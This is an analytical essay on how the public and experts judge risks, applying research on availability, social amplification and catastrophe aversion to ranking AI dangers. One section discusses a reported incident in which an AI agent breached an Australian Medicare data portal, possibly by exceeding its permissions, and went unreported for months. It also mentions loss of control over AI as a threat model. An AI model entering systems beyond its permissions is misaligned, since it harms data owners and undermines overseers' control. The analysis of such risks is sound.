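Few people have experienced an AI danger more serious than a scam call, so they judge the rest from news, films and conversation. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described how people without statistics often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the *availability heuristic*. It usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

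In one of their studies, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of the consonants, and the median guess was that they were twice as common there. Offering people money for accuracy did not help. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter.

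People can't recall examples of an event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that they instead try to imagine how it could come about, and judge it likely if a convincing story comes easily. They expected readers to recognize from their own lives that a nuclear war started by a malfunction seems more likely for a while after watching a film about one. But this was an everyday observation, and their experiments were mostly about words, letters and combinations, so applying the idea to lethal hazards requires separate evidence.

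### Judging causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) supplied much of that evidence. In one experiment, students and members of the League of Women Voters saw 106 pairs of causes of death and said which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and how many times more. In another, 74 people estimated the yearly US deaths from each of 41 causes. As a starting point, the researchers gave some of them the true figure for motor vehicle accidents (50,000 deaths a year) and others the true figure for electrocution (1,000).

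The table shows some estimates from the motor vehicle group. The last column divides each estimate by the group's typical guess for a cause with the same true toll, so a figure above 1 means people overestimated that cause compared with others about as common.

| Cause of death | True yearly deaths | Judged yearly deaths | Judged ÷ typical guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 1.97 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 |
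| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.32 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.77 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 | 0.69 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. For this group, the switch came at about 800 deaths a year. Participants also consistently overestimated some causes and underestimated others, regardless of the true toll. They thought tornadoes killed five times as many people as lightning, although the two killed about the same number.

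The size of the first bias depends partly on the starting figure. The group that started from electrocution put botulism at 88 deaths rather than 379. The second bias hardly changed, since the two groups' errors on particular causes correlated at 0.91. Slovic's finding that lay people's estimates of death tolls were somewhat like the technical ones also holds loosely, because the estimates rose with the true figures. But the true tolls ranged from one death a year to 1.7 million, and anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than botulism will do fairly well over such a range.

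To find the source of the second bias, the researchers examined 184 days of the local newspaper, the *Eugene Register-Guard*. It reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, though suicide killed more people, and it reported no deaths from diabetes. The frequency of the newspaper's reports on a cause predicted the errors in the direct estimates better than any other single measure. Of the seven causes that stood out for killing many people in one episode, six were among the ten that participants overestimated most. Some of the extra fear of catastrophic hazards may therefore come from an inflated estimate of their probability, which an analyst can check, rather than from a considered view that mass deaths are worse.

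This doesn't prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may print what readers already find frightening, and students see little of the diseases that kill old people. Warning people about the errors made little difference. The researchers told a new group how publicity and memorability distort such estimates and asked it to improve on earlier answers. On average, 53.8% of its answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52.4% in a group that had no warning. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that these biases might be even stronger for hazards with no adequate statistics, and that experts who rely on memory share them. Both concerns apply to anyone ranking AI dangers.

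### Dangers without a precedent

Availability can also make people fear a danger too little. Tversky and Kahneman quoted the geographer Robert Kates, who had found that people on flood plains did not worry about floods worse than those they had recently lived through. Remembered false alarms can have a similar effect. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* points out that people who easily recall precautions that proved unnecessary may decide there is nothing to fear, which was a serious problem for some people in New Orleans.

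Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argued that societies neglect rare global catastrophes for related reasons. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people sharing a resource, such as a fishery, each have an incentive to take too much. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener for a Cambridge center on existential risk, notes that societies can learn from experience how to solve that problem. A catastrophe that happens once, or never, gives them no chance to learn this way. Wiener adds that people grow numb as the number of victims rises, and that legal penalties deter too little when the damage would exceed anything the culprit could pay. On this view, the best reason to act early is that nobody can learn from the first mistake, rather than that the risk is uncertain.

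People can remember cases of several AI dangers. Suicides linked to chatbots have named victims and bereaved parents, and stories about fraud describe cloned voices and emptied bank accounts. Intrusions by AI agents are a more recent example. Nobody can recall an engineered pandemic that AI helped to cause, or an AI system that permanently escaped human control, so people have to imagine the pandemic from COVID-19 and the loss of control mostly from films.

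If Wiener is right, we would expect people to neglect those last two dangers. Polls only partly support this, because most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Fiction may explain their concern. It provides a ready story about machines taking over, and Tversky and Kahneman thought a ready story was enough to make an event seem likely. But a film can make a danger easy to imagine without giving people real victims to grieve for. That may be why existential risk did worse in the Seismic Foundation's message test than weapons of mass destruction, which have killed people.

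A danger can also have many victims and still be hard to recall. Diabetes and emphysema were examples in 1978. Their closest equivalents in AI are probably harms that happen one at a time and leave little to report, such as a small fraud that the victim is too embarrassed to mention or a job application that software wrongly rejects. An analyst who corrects only for the neglect of unprecedented catastrophes will overlook these harms.

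People's estimates of AI risk can shift without any incident. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after an event in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

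The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study also cannot show whether a vivid story or a good argument changed their estimates, because either would affect people new to the subject most. It does show that newcomers' estimates are easy to change, so a poll taken just after a burst of publicity may reflect the publicity as much as settled opinion.

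### How alarm spreads

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how the availability heuristic can spread fear through a society. In an *availability cascade*, people express a fear, which makes the danger easier for others to bring to mind and so more believable, and those people then express the fear too. Some join in because they know little and assume that others know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet to protect their reputations. Activists, companies and officials may act as *availability entrepreneurs*, pushing the process along to serve their own aims, selfish or not. If millions of people independently become afraid after the same plane crash, that is not a cascade, because nobody's reaction caused anybody else's.

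Their main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there by 1953, and the city later built houses beside the site. In 1976, after years of heavy rain and snow, the old canal overflowed. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. In early 1978, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that these levels were not threatening. The local newspaper kept printing residents' complaints. One resident, Lois Gibbs, read the stories and went door to door to organize her neighbors. They had no way to judge the chemicals for themselves, and they learned from one another to fear them.

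Concern for reputation then began to shape the response. The state health commissioner declared an emergency in August 1978, and the governor, who was fighting a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families. Scientists soon began to say that the danger was exaggerated, but anyone who questioned the alarming studies risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In May 1980, newspapers reported that a leaked study, later discredited by reviewers, had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Residents took two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites. In 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems.

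In 1999, Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved a significant risk to the residents, but they relied heavily on a book by Aaron Wildavsky, a skeptic about environmental scares. They anticipated this kind of objection and argued that a reader who disputes one example can still accept the mechanism. That is true, but the mechanism alone does not show that a fear is mistaken. Kuran and Sunstein count the American civil rights movement among their cascades and say that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. If fear of AI spread this way, a planner would still have to examine the danger itself.

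*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives a broader account, which covers dangers that fade from view as well as those that gain attention. It compares the spread of information about a hazard to a signal passing through a series of amplifiers. Scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and groups of friends select some of the reports of an event, interpret them, attach values to them and pass on a stronger or weaker version. People respond by changing what they buy, protesting or demanding regulation. These responses have further effects, which start another round and can reach people far from the original event.

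In one of their cases, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but alarmed customers stopped distinguishing between producers, and worldwide consumption fell by more than 25%. An accident at one AI company could similarly turn people against every AI company's products, including those with a different design.

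The people who assess a risk can be the first to change how the public sees it. In 1984, when Americans were worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, the EPA focused on those two routes of exposure to the pesticide ethylene dibromide. The agency knew that leaded gasoline was also releasing significant amounts into the air, but the public heard about the food and water. By contrast, Kasperson and colleagues list smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that aroused little interest.

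Kasperson and colleagues presented this as a framework for later research, and it did not yet predict which events would grow or fade. HSE (2001), a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found it useful for raising questions but unable to explain fully how the media affect people. The report argued that the public combines news with personal experience rather than passively absorbing what experts and journalists supply, and that the media respond to their audiences' concerns. The amount of AI coverage is therefore a poor measure of its effect on fear, because fear also creates demand for coverage.

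### Small accidents as warnings

People react to what an accident seems to reveal about future risk, as well as to the damage it does. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, asked people to rate ten hypothetical accidents. How much participants would worry, and how much effort they wanted put into prevention, depended more on how informative an accident seemed than on how many people it killed. An accident's *signal value* is how much people can learn from it about the chance of similar or worse accidents. Kasperson and colleagues contrast a train wreck, which can kill many people without disturbing society much because everyone understands trains, with a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory, which may make people think that nobody has the technology under control.

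The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues judged that the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, so a count of deaths would miss nearly all of the accident's effects. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and increased opposition to nuclear power. It may also have made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

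It can be reasonable to care more about what an accident reveals about a technology than about how many people it kills. Suppose an analyst starts with no idea how often a technology fails. After k failures in n trials, a standard estimate of the chance of failure next time is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For a new technology that has worked in all ten trials, the estimate is 1/12, or 8.3%. If the eleventh trial fails, the estimate nearly doubles to 2/13, or 15.4%. For a familiar technology that has failed 10 times in 10,000 trials, one more failure raises the estimate only from 0.110% to 0.120%. The formula does not include the number of deaths, so a harmless failure raises the estimate as much as a lethal one.

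An incident in Australia is a good test of this reasoning for AI. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The two judgments are compatible if the breach matters mainly as evidence about future breaches. He may also have meant that nobody should enter a government system without permission, however little harm follows, which is an objection to the act itself and implies no prediction.

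The breach is stronger evidence for some worries than for others. For each worry, an analyst should ask how much more likely the breach was if the worry is justified than if it is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a breach had a 50% chance of happening in a year if companies cannot reliably contain their agents, and a 5% chance if they can. The breach then multiplies the odds of poor containment by ten. It is almost no evidence about whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen, since it was about equally likely either way. The delay in telling the government is separate evidence about whether officials will hear of the next incident in time. Kasperson and colleagues likewise noted that some events suggest managers are concealing a risk.

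An analyst who treats the breach as a warning of catastrophe also has to show that small and large failures share a cause. If the agent entered the portal because it exceeded its permissions to pursue a task, a more capable agent with wider access might do the same on a larger scale. If the cause was one badly secured portal, the lesson is narrower. The number of opportunities for a breach matters too, and news reports seldom include it. One breach in a hundred opportunities would be alarming, while one in a hundred million might show that containment usually works.

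People are most likely to overreact by counting the same incident many times. A hundred articles about one breach are evidence of only one breach, but they make breaches much easier to recall, and Kasperson and colleagues note that people tend to believe a statement more when several sources repeat it. Better disclosure can also mislead, because a company that starts publishing its incidents will seem to have more of them than one that doesn't. Even a sound inference can lead to a bad response. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of operation.

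Taking comfort from the small damage is just as mistaken. If luck alone kept the effects minor, they are a poor guide to how bad the next incident could be.

### Has concern about AI followed the incidents?

Australians feared AI attacks before they heard about the Medicare breach, so the breach cannot have caused that fear. ANU Reporter, the Australian National University's magazine, describes two national surveys, from November 2024 and July 2025, with more than 12,000 respondents in all. Respondents rated the weaponization of AI as the most serious of 15 threats to national security over the next decade, ahead of a severe economic crisis, and 77% were concerned that someone could use AI to attack Australian people and businesses. The breach also isn't quite the danger they had in mind, since the survey covered people using AI as a weapon, not agents exceeding their instructions.

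American polls are also hard to explain by incidents alone. Worry about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not conservatives, though the same events were in the news for both. If remembered incidents drove concern directly, it should have risen in both groups. The split fits better with the idea that people learn what an incident means from those around them, and Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades that stay within one part of society.

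A survey could test this by asking the same people about several AI dangers shortly before and after a well-publicized incident. If people learn selectively from incidents, a breach by an AI agent should raise concern about loss of control and perhaps cyberattack, but not about engineered pandemics. If every fear rose at once, that would suggest the incident had made AI as a whole seem more threatening, which would be little help in ranking the dangers.

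## Do people give extra weight to many deaths at once?

When researchers ask people to compare one accident that kills 100 people with 100 accidents that kill one person each, most do not give the large accident extra weight. Slovic did find that people see a hazard as riskier if it could kill many people at once, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that people seemed to accept far more harm from many small accidents than from a few severe ones. If people did want large accidents to count for more, a planner would have a reason to put engineered pandemics ahead of a danger that kills more people on average but one at a time.

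### A formula for extra weight

Risk analysts wrote the supposed preference as a formula in which the harm to society from an accident that kills N people is N^α. If α is 1, every death counts equally. If α is more than 1, a death counts for more when many others die in the same accident, and if α is less than 1, it counts for less. Analysts have proposed values of 1.2, 2 and 3. With α = 2, an accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 10,000 accidents that kill one person each.

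Small changes in α can reverse a ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that domain A has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that kills 100,000 people, perhaps a pandemic that AI helped to cause. Domain B causes 200 separate deaths a year, perhaps from bad medical advice. A's score is 0.001 × 100,000^α, and B's is 200 × 1^α, which is 200 for any α.

| α | Score of domain A | Score of domain B |
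|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.06 | about 200 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 10,000,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 200 |

The ranking reverses at about α = 1.06. At that value, each death in the large event counts about twice as much as a death on its own, which makes up for A having half as many expected deaths. With α = 2, A ranks higher until its yearly probability falls to 1 in 50 million, so the method is very close to ranking by worst case.

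Raising α from 1 to 1.2 multiplies A's score by ten, and so does raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic to within a factor of ten, so two analysts who agree about α can still disagree about the ranking.

### The 1984 choice experiment

For their 1984 paper on fatal accidents, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the number of accidents that kill one person or the number of those that kill 300. According to Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, more than 70% chose to reduce the small accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut the expected number of deaths by 10%. When the size of the large accident was uncertain, support for preventing it rose from under 30% to about 43%.

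Slovic and colleagues concluded that people fear nuclear power because they think an accident could cause an enormous number of deaths, not because they give extra weight to each death in a large accident. Their evidence was that people gave very high estimates of the *disaster multiplier*, the ratio of deaths in a disastrous year to deaths in an average year.

An analyst can easily mistake a belief in a large N for a large α. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths from the worst accident and counts them all equally would give it a score of 100,000. An analyst who assumes that this person accepts the official figure of 3,300 would need α = 1.42 to explain the same score, and would wrongly conclude that the person has a special horror of mass death. The distinction matters because better evidence about reactors could change a belief about N, but not a view about how much each death should count.

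The 1984 paper rejected every formula based on N alone, partly because of the signal value of small accidents.

### Catastrophe aversion

Rheinberger and Treich generalize the question and review the evidence on it. They compare two distributions of deaths, D and D′, with the same expected number. D is *more catastrophic* than D′ if E[f(D)] ≤ E[f(D′)] for every concave function f. E is the average over all possible outcomes, and a concave function is one whose graph never bends upward. In practice, D has more of its probability at the extremes (very many deaths or very few) than D′ does.

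*Catastrophe aversion* is a preference for D′, the less spread-out distribution. *Catastrophe acceptance* is a preference for D, and a catastrophe-neutral person is indifferent between the two. Someone who follows the N^α formula is averse if α is above 1 and accepting if it is below 1.

The US president and vice president do not fly together. If every flight had a 1% chance of crashing, flying together would mean a 1% chance that both die, while flying separately would mean a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way, but flying separately makes it less likely that both die, so the rule is catastrophe-averse. The economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly and know that one of four planes is defective. He thought they should all take the same plane, since that nearly removes the chance that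 some of them will be left to grieve for the others. His advice is catastrophe-accepting, and it seems as sensible as the rule for the president.

Catastrophe aversion takes account of all possible outcomes, so it differs from ranking dangers only by their worst outcomes. The definition alone cannot rank domains A and B, because their expected deaths differ. Ranking them requires a specific formula, such as N^α with a chosen value of α.

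### What the studies found

Of the 19 entries in Rheinberger and Treich's table of studies, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three show mixed results. Some papers supply two entries, so these are not 19 independent studies.

In 1995, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents.

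Two of the three findings of aversion to many deaths at once are weak. In a 1982 study, 100 of 118 people preferred to sacrifice one person for certain rather than expose 100 people to a 1-in-100 risk each. When Keller and Sarin repeated it, 42 of 53 people preferred to expose the 100 people to the risk. In the second finding, 22 senior French officials showed strong aversion, but Rheinberger and Treich point out that these officials were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. Swedish administrators were more evenly divided in a 2012 study of traffic safety. About 40% wanted to prevent large accidents, about 40% wanted to prevent small ones, and the rest had no preference.

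The third finding, by Itaoka and colleagues in 2006, was that respondents paid attention to how many people a nuclear accident would kill and not to how likely it was. That may be *probability neglect*, reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to its likelihood. By contrast, Rheinberger's own study of road accidents estimated an α of 0.84, which would reduce domain A's score from 100 to about 16. The attitude may depend on the hazard, since nuclear accidents are rare and outside a person's control, while drivers feel they have some control over road accidents. AI-assisted pandemics and loss of control over AI resemble nuclear accidents in this respect, so there is good reason not to apply the road figure to them.

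The evidence is also limited because all the choices about deaths were hypothetical, few people are used to deciding as a social planner, and most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Wording also strongly affects people's choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% preferred a guaranteed outcome to a gamble when the options described lives saved, but 78% preferred the gamble when the same options described deaths. When Druckman (2001) described both lives saved and deaths, 43% chose the guaranteed outcome. A researcher could therefore make the public appear catastrophe-averse, or not, by choosing the wording.

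The studies also asked what people prefer, which may not be what they think is right. Yeo asked about moral requirements instead in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*. In one case, a ship's captain can save exactly 45 of 50 stranded people or take a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Participants said whether the captain must choose the certain rescue, must choose the gamble or may choose either. In this case and a similar one about toxic gas, the fewest participants said that caution was morally required, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. About half the participants failed an attention check, which left 201 usable answers. Yeo did not test probabilities below 10% and warns that the results may not extend to tiny chances of enormous losses.

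Some evidence does point to aversion. *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health* reports substantial risk aversion when people chose between health outcomes for groups, although those outcomes were not deaths.

### Fairness and catastrophe

Some people who choose the more catastrophic option may want to be fair. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that preferring equal individual risks implies accepting the more catastrophic option, if the risks are independent and the expected number of deaths stays the same.

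Equalizing two people's risks of death, while keeping the expected number of deaths the same, makes it more likely both that they all die and that they all survive. Suppose one person has a 15% chance of dying and the other has an independent 5% chance. The chance that both die is 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.75%, and the chance that both survive is 80.75%. If each has a 10% chance instead, the expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but the chance that both die rises to 1% and the chance that both survive rises to 81%.

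Keller and Sarin offered people a similar choice on a larger scale. There was not enough serum to protect 100 islanders fully from a disease. A health officer could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10% risk, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Either way, the expected number of deaths was ten. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, which carried a slightly larger chance of many deaths. They also judged that option fairer, and may not have noticed the larger chance, let alone wanted it.

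This matters for AI because a ranking of dangers cannot meet every reasonable goal at once. Rheinberger and Treich quote a 1990 paper by Lichtenstein and colleagues, which concluded that a planner can achieve only one of three goals: fewest deaths, equal risk or avoiding catastrophe. But Keeney's proof that equal risk conflicts with avoiding catastrophe assumes that one person's death doesn't make anyone else's more likely. That assumption fails in a pandemic, and in such cases the two goals are certain to conflict only under further conditions.

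People may also dislike outcomes in which some die while others survive. Rheinberger and Treich think this dislike may be the most important explanation for catastrophe acceptance. Taken to its limit, the dislike favors situations in which everybody lives or everybody dies. Few people who dislike singling out victims in a train crash would accept that conclusion about human extinction.

### Psychic numbing

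Another explanation is *psychic numbing*, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. Slovic, whose map of hazards made catastrophic potential famous, is also one of its best-known proponents. CSER's *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, which summarizes a lecture he gave with Scott Slovic, explains that large numbers get too little weight in decisions unless they evoke feeling. Psychic numbing is compatible with catastrophic potential making a hazard seem riskier, because a person can find a hazard that might kill 10,000 people riskier than one that might kill 100 without finding it 100 times as bad. In the formula, this corresponds to an α between 0 and 1.

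Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of 12 projects to save people from floods. On average they gave £13,175 to save one person in the UK, but only about £7 per person to save more than 10,000. The spending limit accounts for much of that drop, because £100,000 split among 10,812 people is about £9 each. The smaller projects are better evidence, since few participants reached the limit on them. To save 32 people, participants gave £721 per person, a total only 75% higher than they gave to save one. Brain scans of the same people showed weaker responses as the number of British lives at risk rose, and stronger responses as possible financial losses rose.

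Fear for oneself seems to level off too. In the experiments in *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012), people read that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week. They feared 100 deaths more than 10, but 1,000 no more than 100. In one experiment, which asked Spanish students about a disease, fear rose by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 between 10 and 100 deaths, and did not rise between 100 and 1,000. Losing 1,000 euros upset people more than losing 100, so the plateau was not due to the two numbers seeming alike.

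Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that dread peaks when a threat could kill everyone a person knows. In one of their surveys, the median person had a social circle of 77 people and needed 100 deaths to feel the greatest fear. But people with larger circles did not reliably need more deaths, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that fear levels off. If fear does stop growing at about 100 deaths, planners can't use its strength to judge whether a danger threatens a thousand people or a billion.

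### Do people judge extinction differently?

AI disasters on the scale that worries safety researchers would kill far more people than the accidents in most of these studies. The largest example in Rheinberger and Treich's table comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described three problems that each cause 200 expected deaths. The first has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third kills 200 for certain. Sunstein argued that the first deserves priority, because losing two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He also worried that it would often come last in practice, and the table classifies his evidence as catastrophe acceptance.

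Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Just 23% in a British sample and 19% in an American one chose the difference between the second and third, although only extinction rules out recovery.

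This is weaker evidence against extra weight than it looks. Under the N^α formula, the second difference is greater only if α is above about 3.1, so even someone using the highest proposed value would agree with the majority. Thinking about the future changed people's answers. The British figure rose to 50% when the researchers reminded participants that survivors could go on to a long future, and to 77% when they described that future as wonderful. The American figures rose to 39% and 67%. No exponent on the number of deaths can represent this concern, because it is about people who do not exist yet.

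The newest large study finds that people take human extinction seriously but do not rank it first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, but the question did not mention any trade-offs. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

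Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median American answer was 30%, though the same people put the actual chance at 5%. In China the figures were 40% and 15%. A 30% chance of killing eight billion people within a century amounts to 24 million expected deaths a year, which is a very high threshold if people give extra weight to mass deaths. Doubt that anything would help probably doesn't fully explain the high threshold, since 92% of the first American sample thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

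Two experiments tried to change these priorities. In one, participants first said how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. This halved the threshold they then gave for extinction, from 20% to 9.5%. In the other, participants had a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by harms, which left the threshold almost unchanged but lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Neither experiment changed how much priority participants gave to extinction compared with other issues. People's priorities may therefore not come from calculations about likelihood and harm at all. If so, it makes little sense to look for an α behind them.

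These findings also make it less likely that giving extra weight to many deaths at once explains why half of the Australians surveyed refused to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for longer lives.

### Dreaded ways to die

People may also think some kinds of death are worse than others, however many people die at once. Economists study this through the *value of a statistical life*, which they calculate from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, a figure British officials call the value of a prevented fatality. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies this value by the expected number of deaths, so it is catastrophe-neutral, meaning it gives no extra weight to many deaths at once.

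Sunstein proposed in 1997 that governments add a premium for "bad deaths", the kinds that people find especially frightening. *Dread risks* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2006) tried to separate the effect of dread from the effect of people's own chance of dying from each cause. According to *The influence of fear in decisions* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2009), Chilton and colleagues found that dread accounted for 98% of the value people placed on preventing a death in a rail accident and 97% for a fire in a public place, but only 18% for a car accident. These percentages are shares of each value, so they don't show that people would pay more to prevent a rail death than a road death. Chanel and Chichilnisky also cite a study by Viscusi in which people valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural-disaster death.

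Officials have mainly applied the idea to cancer. *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* quotes Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which in 2001 valued preventing a cancer death at twice the figure for a road death. The premium was meant to cover the long illness and the dread of dying. The European Commission recommended a factor of 1.5. However, *Estimated values of avoiding cancer risks by cancer site and population* describes using the ordinary value of a statistical life as standard practice among regulators, and notes that economists still debate whether cancer deserves a higher value.

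Unlike α, a dread premium multiplies the weight of every death by the same number, whether one person dies or a million do. Applying the British factor of 2 to the pandemic deaths in domain A would raise its score from 100 to 200, level with domain B, while the European factor of 1.5 would raise it only to 150. There appears to be no official premium for deaths that AI causes, and it is unclear what one would measure. People might dread dying from an engineered disease because of the disease itself, because someone made it deliberately or because AI was involved. A planner who uses both a premium and a high α could easily count the same dread twice.

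### What this means for worst-case AI scenarios

The best-supported case for putting AI-assisted pandemics or loss of control first rests on how many people they could kill (N) and how likely that is. If domain A's event would kill a million people instead of 100,000, its expected deaths would be 1,000 a year, five times domain B's, even with every death weighted equally (α = 1). A planner cannot justify the priority by claiming that the public wants mass deaths to count extra.

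Uncertainty about N can have the same effect. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 10% chance of killing a million. The expected number of deaths is 109,000, so an analyst who plans for the most likely toll of 10,000 will underestimate the danger by a factor of about eleven. Some of the students who switched to preventing the large accident when its size was uncertain may have had this in mind.

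Some arguments still favor giving large disasters extra weight. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, written about fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, argues that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one. By that rule, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. The argument relies on risk aversion, the reason people buy insurance. But people insure themselves because losing their last dollar hurts more than losing their first, and it is not obvious that the thousandth victim of a disaster loses more than the first.

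A better argument is that large disasters do damage that a death count leaves out. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) ran simulations in which many deaths at once reduced a population more over time than the same number of deaths spread out, especially when the victims were children and young adults, who would have had children later. Rheinberger and Treich add that an extreme event could destroy the courts and other institutions that a society needs to recover.

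Some European regulators give large accidents extra weight in their safety limits without stating such reasons. They set a maximum frequency for accidents of each size, and where the limit is catastrophe-averse, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be more than ten times as rare. Rheinberger and Treich object that these limits have little basis in theory. An analyst who expects an AI disaster to destroy institutions or cut off future generations can avoid that objection by leaving α at 1 and adding those losses to the estimate of harm, where other people can see and dispute them.

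## Do AI experts rank the dangers differently from the public?

Specialists in AI risk put weapons and dangerous capabilities at or near the top, while AI researchers in general worry mostly about misuse and misinformation, much as the public does. This differs from the 1970s, when lay people ranked the risk of nuclear power far higher than experts did. A similar gap over AI, with mass-casualty dangers high on the public's list and low on the experts', would have suggested dread as a likely cause. Experts and the public differ far more over how much good AI will do than over how they rank its dangers.

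### How 272 specialists ranked 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed expert ranking so far. The study used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions on AI risk. Nearly half worked at universities, and 4% worked at companies that build the most advanced AI. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

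The 24 risks ranged from biased decisions to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. For each risk, panelists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A risk's mean severity is the average of these levels, numbered 1 to 5. Panelists did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Panelists rated only risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163.

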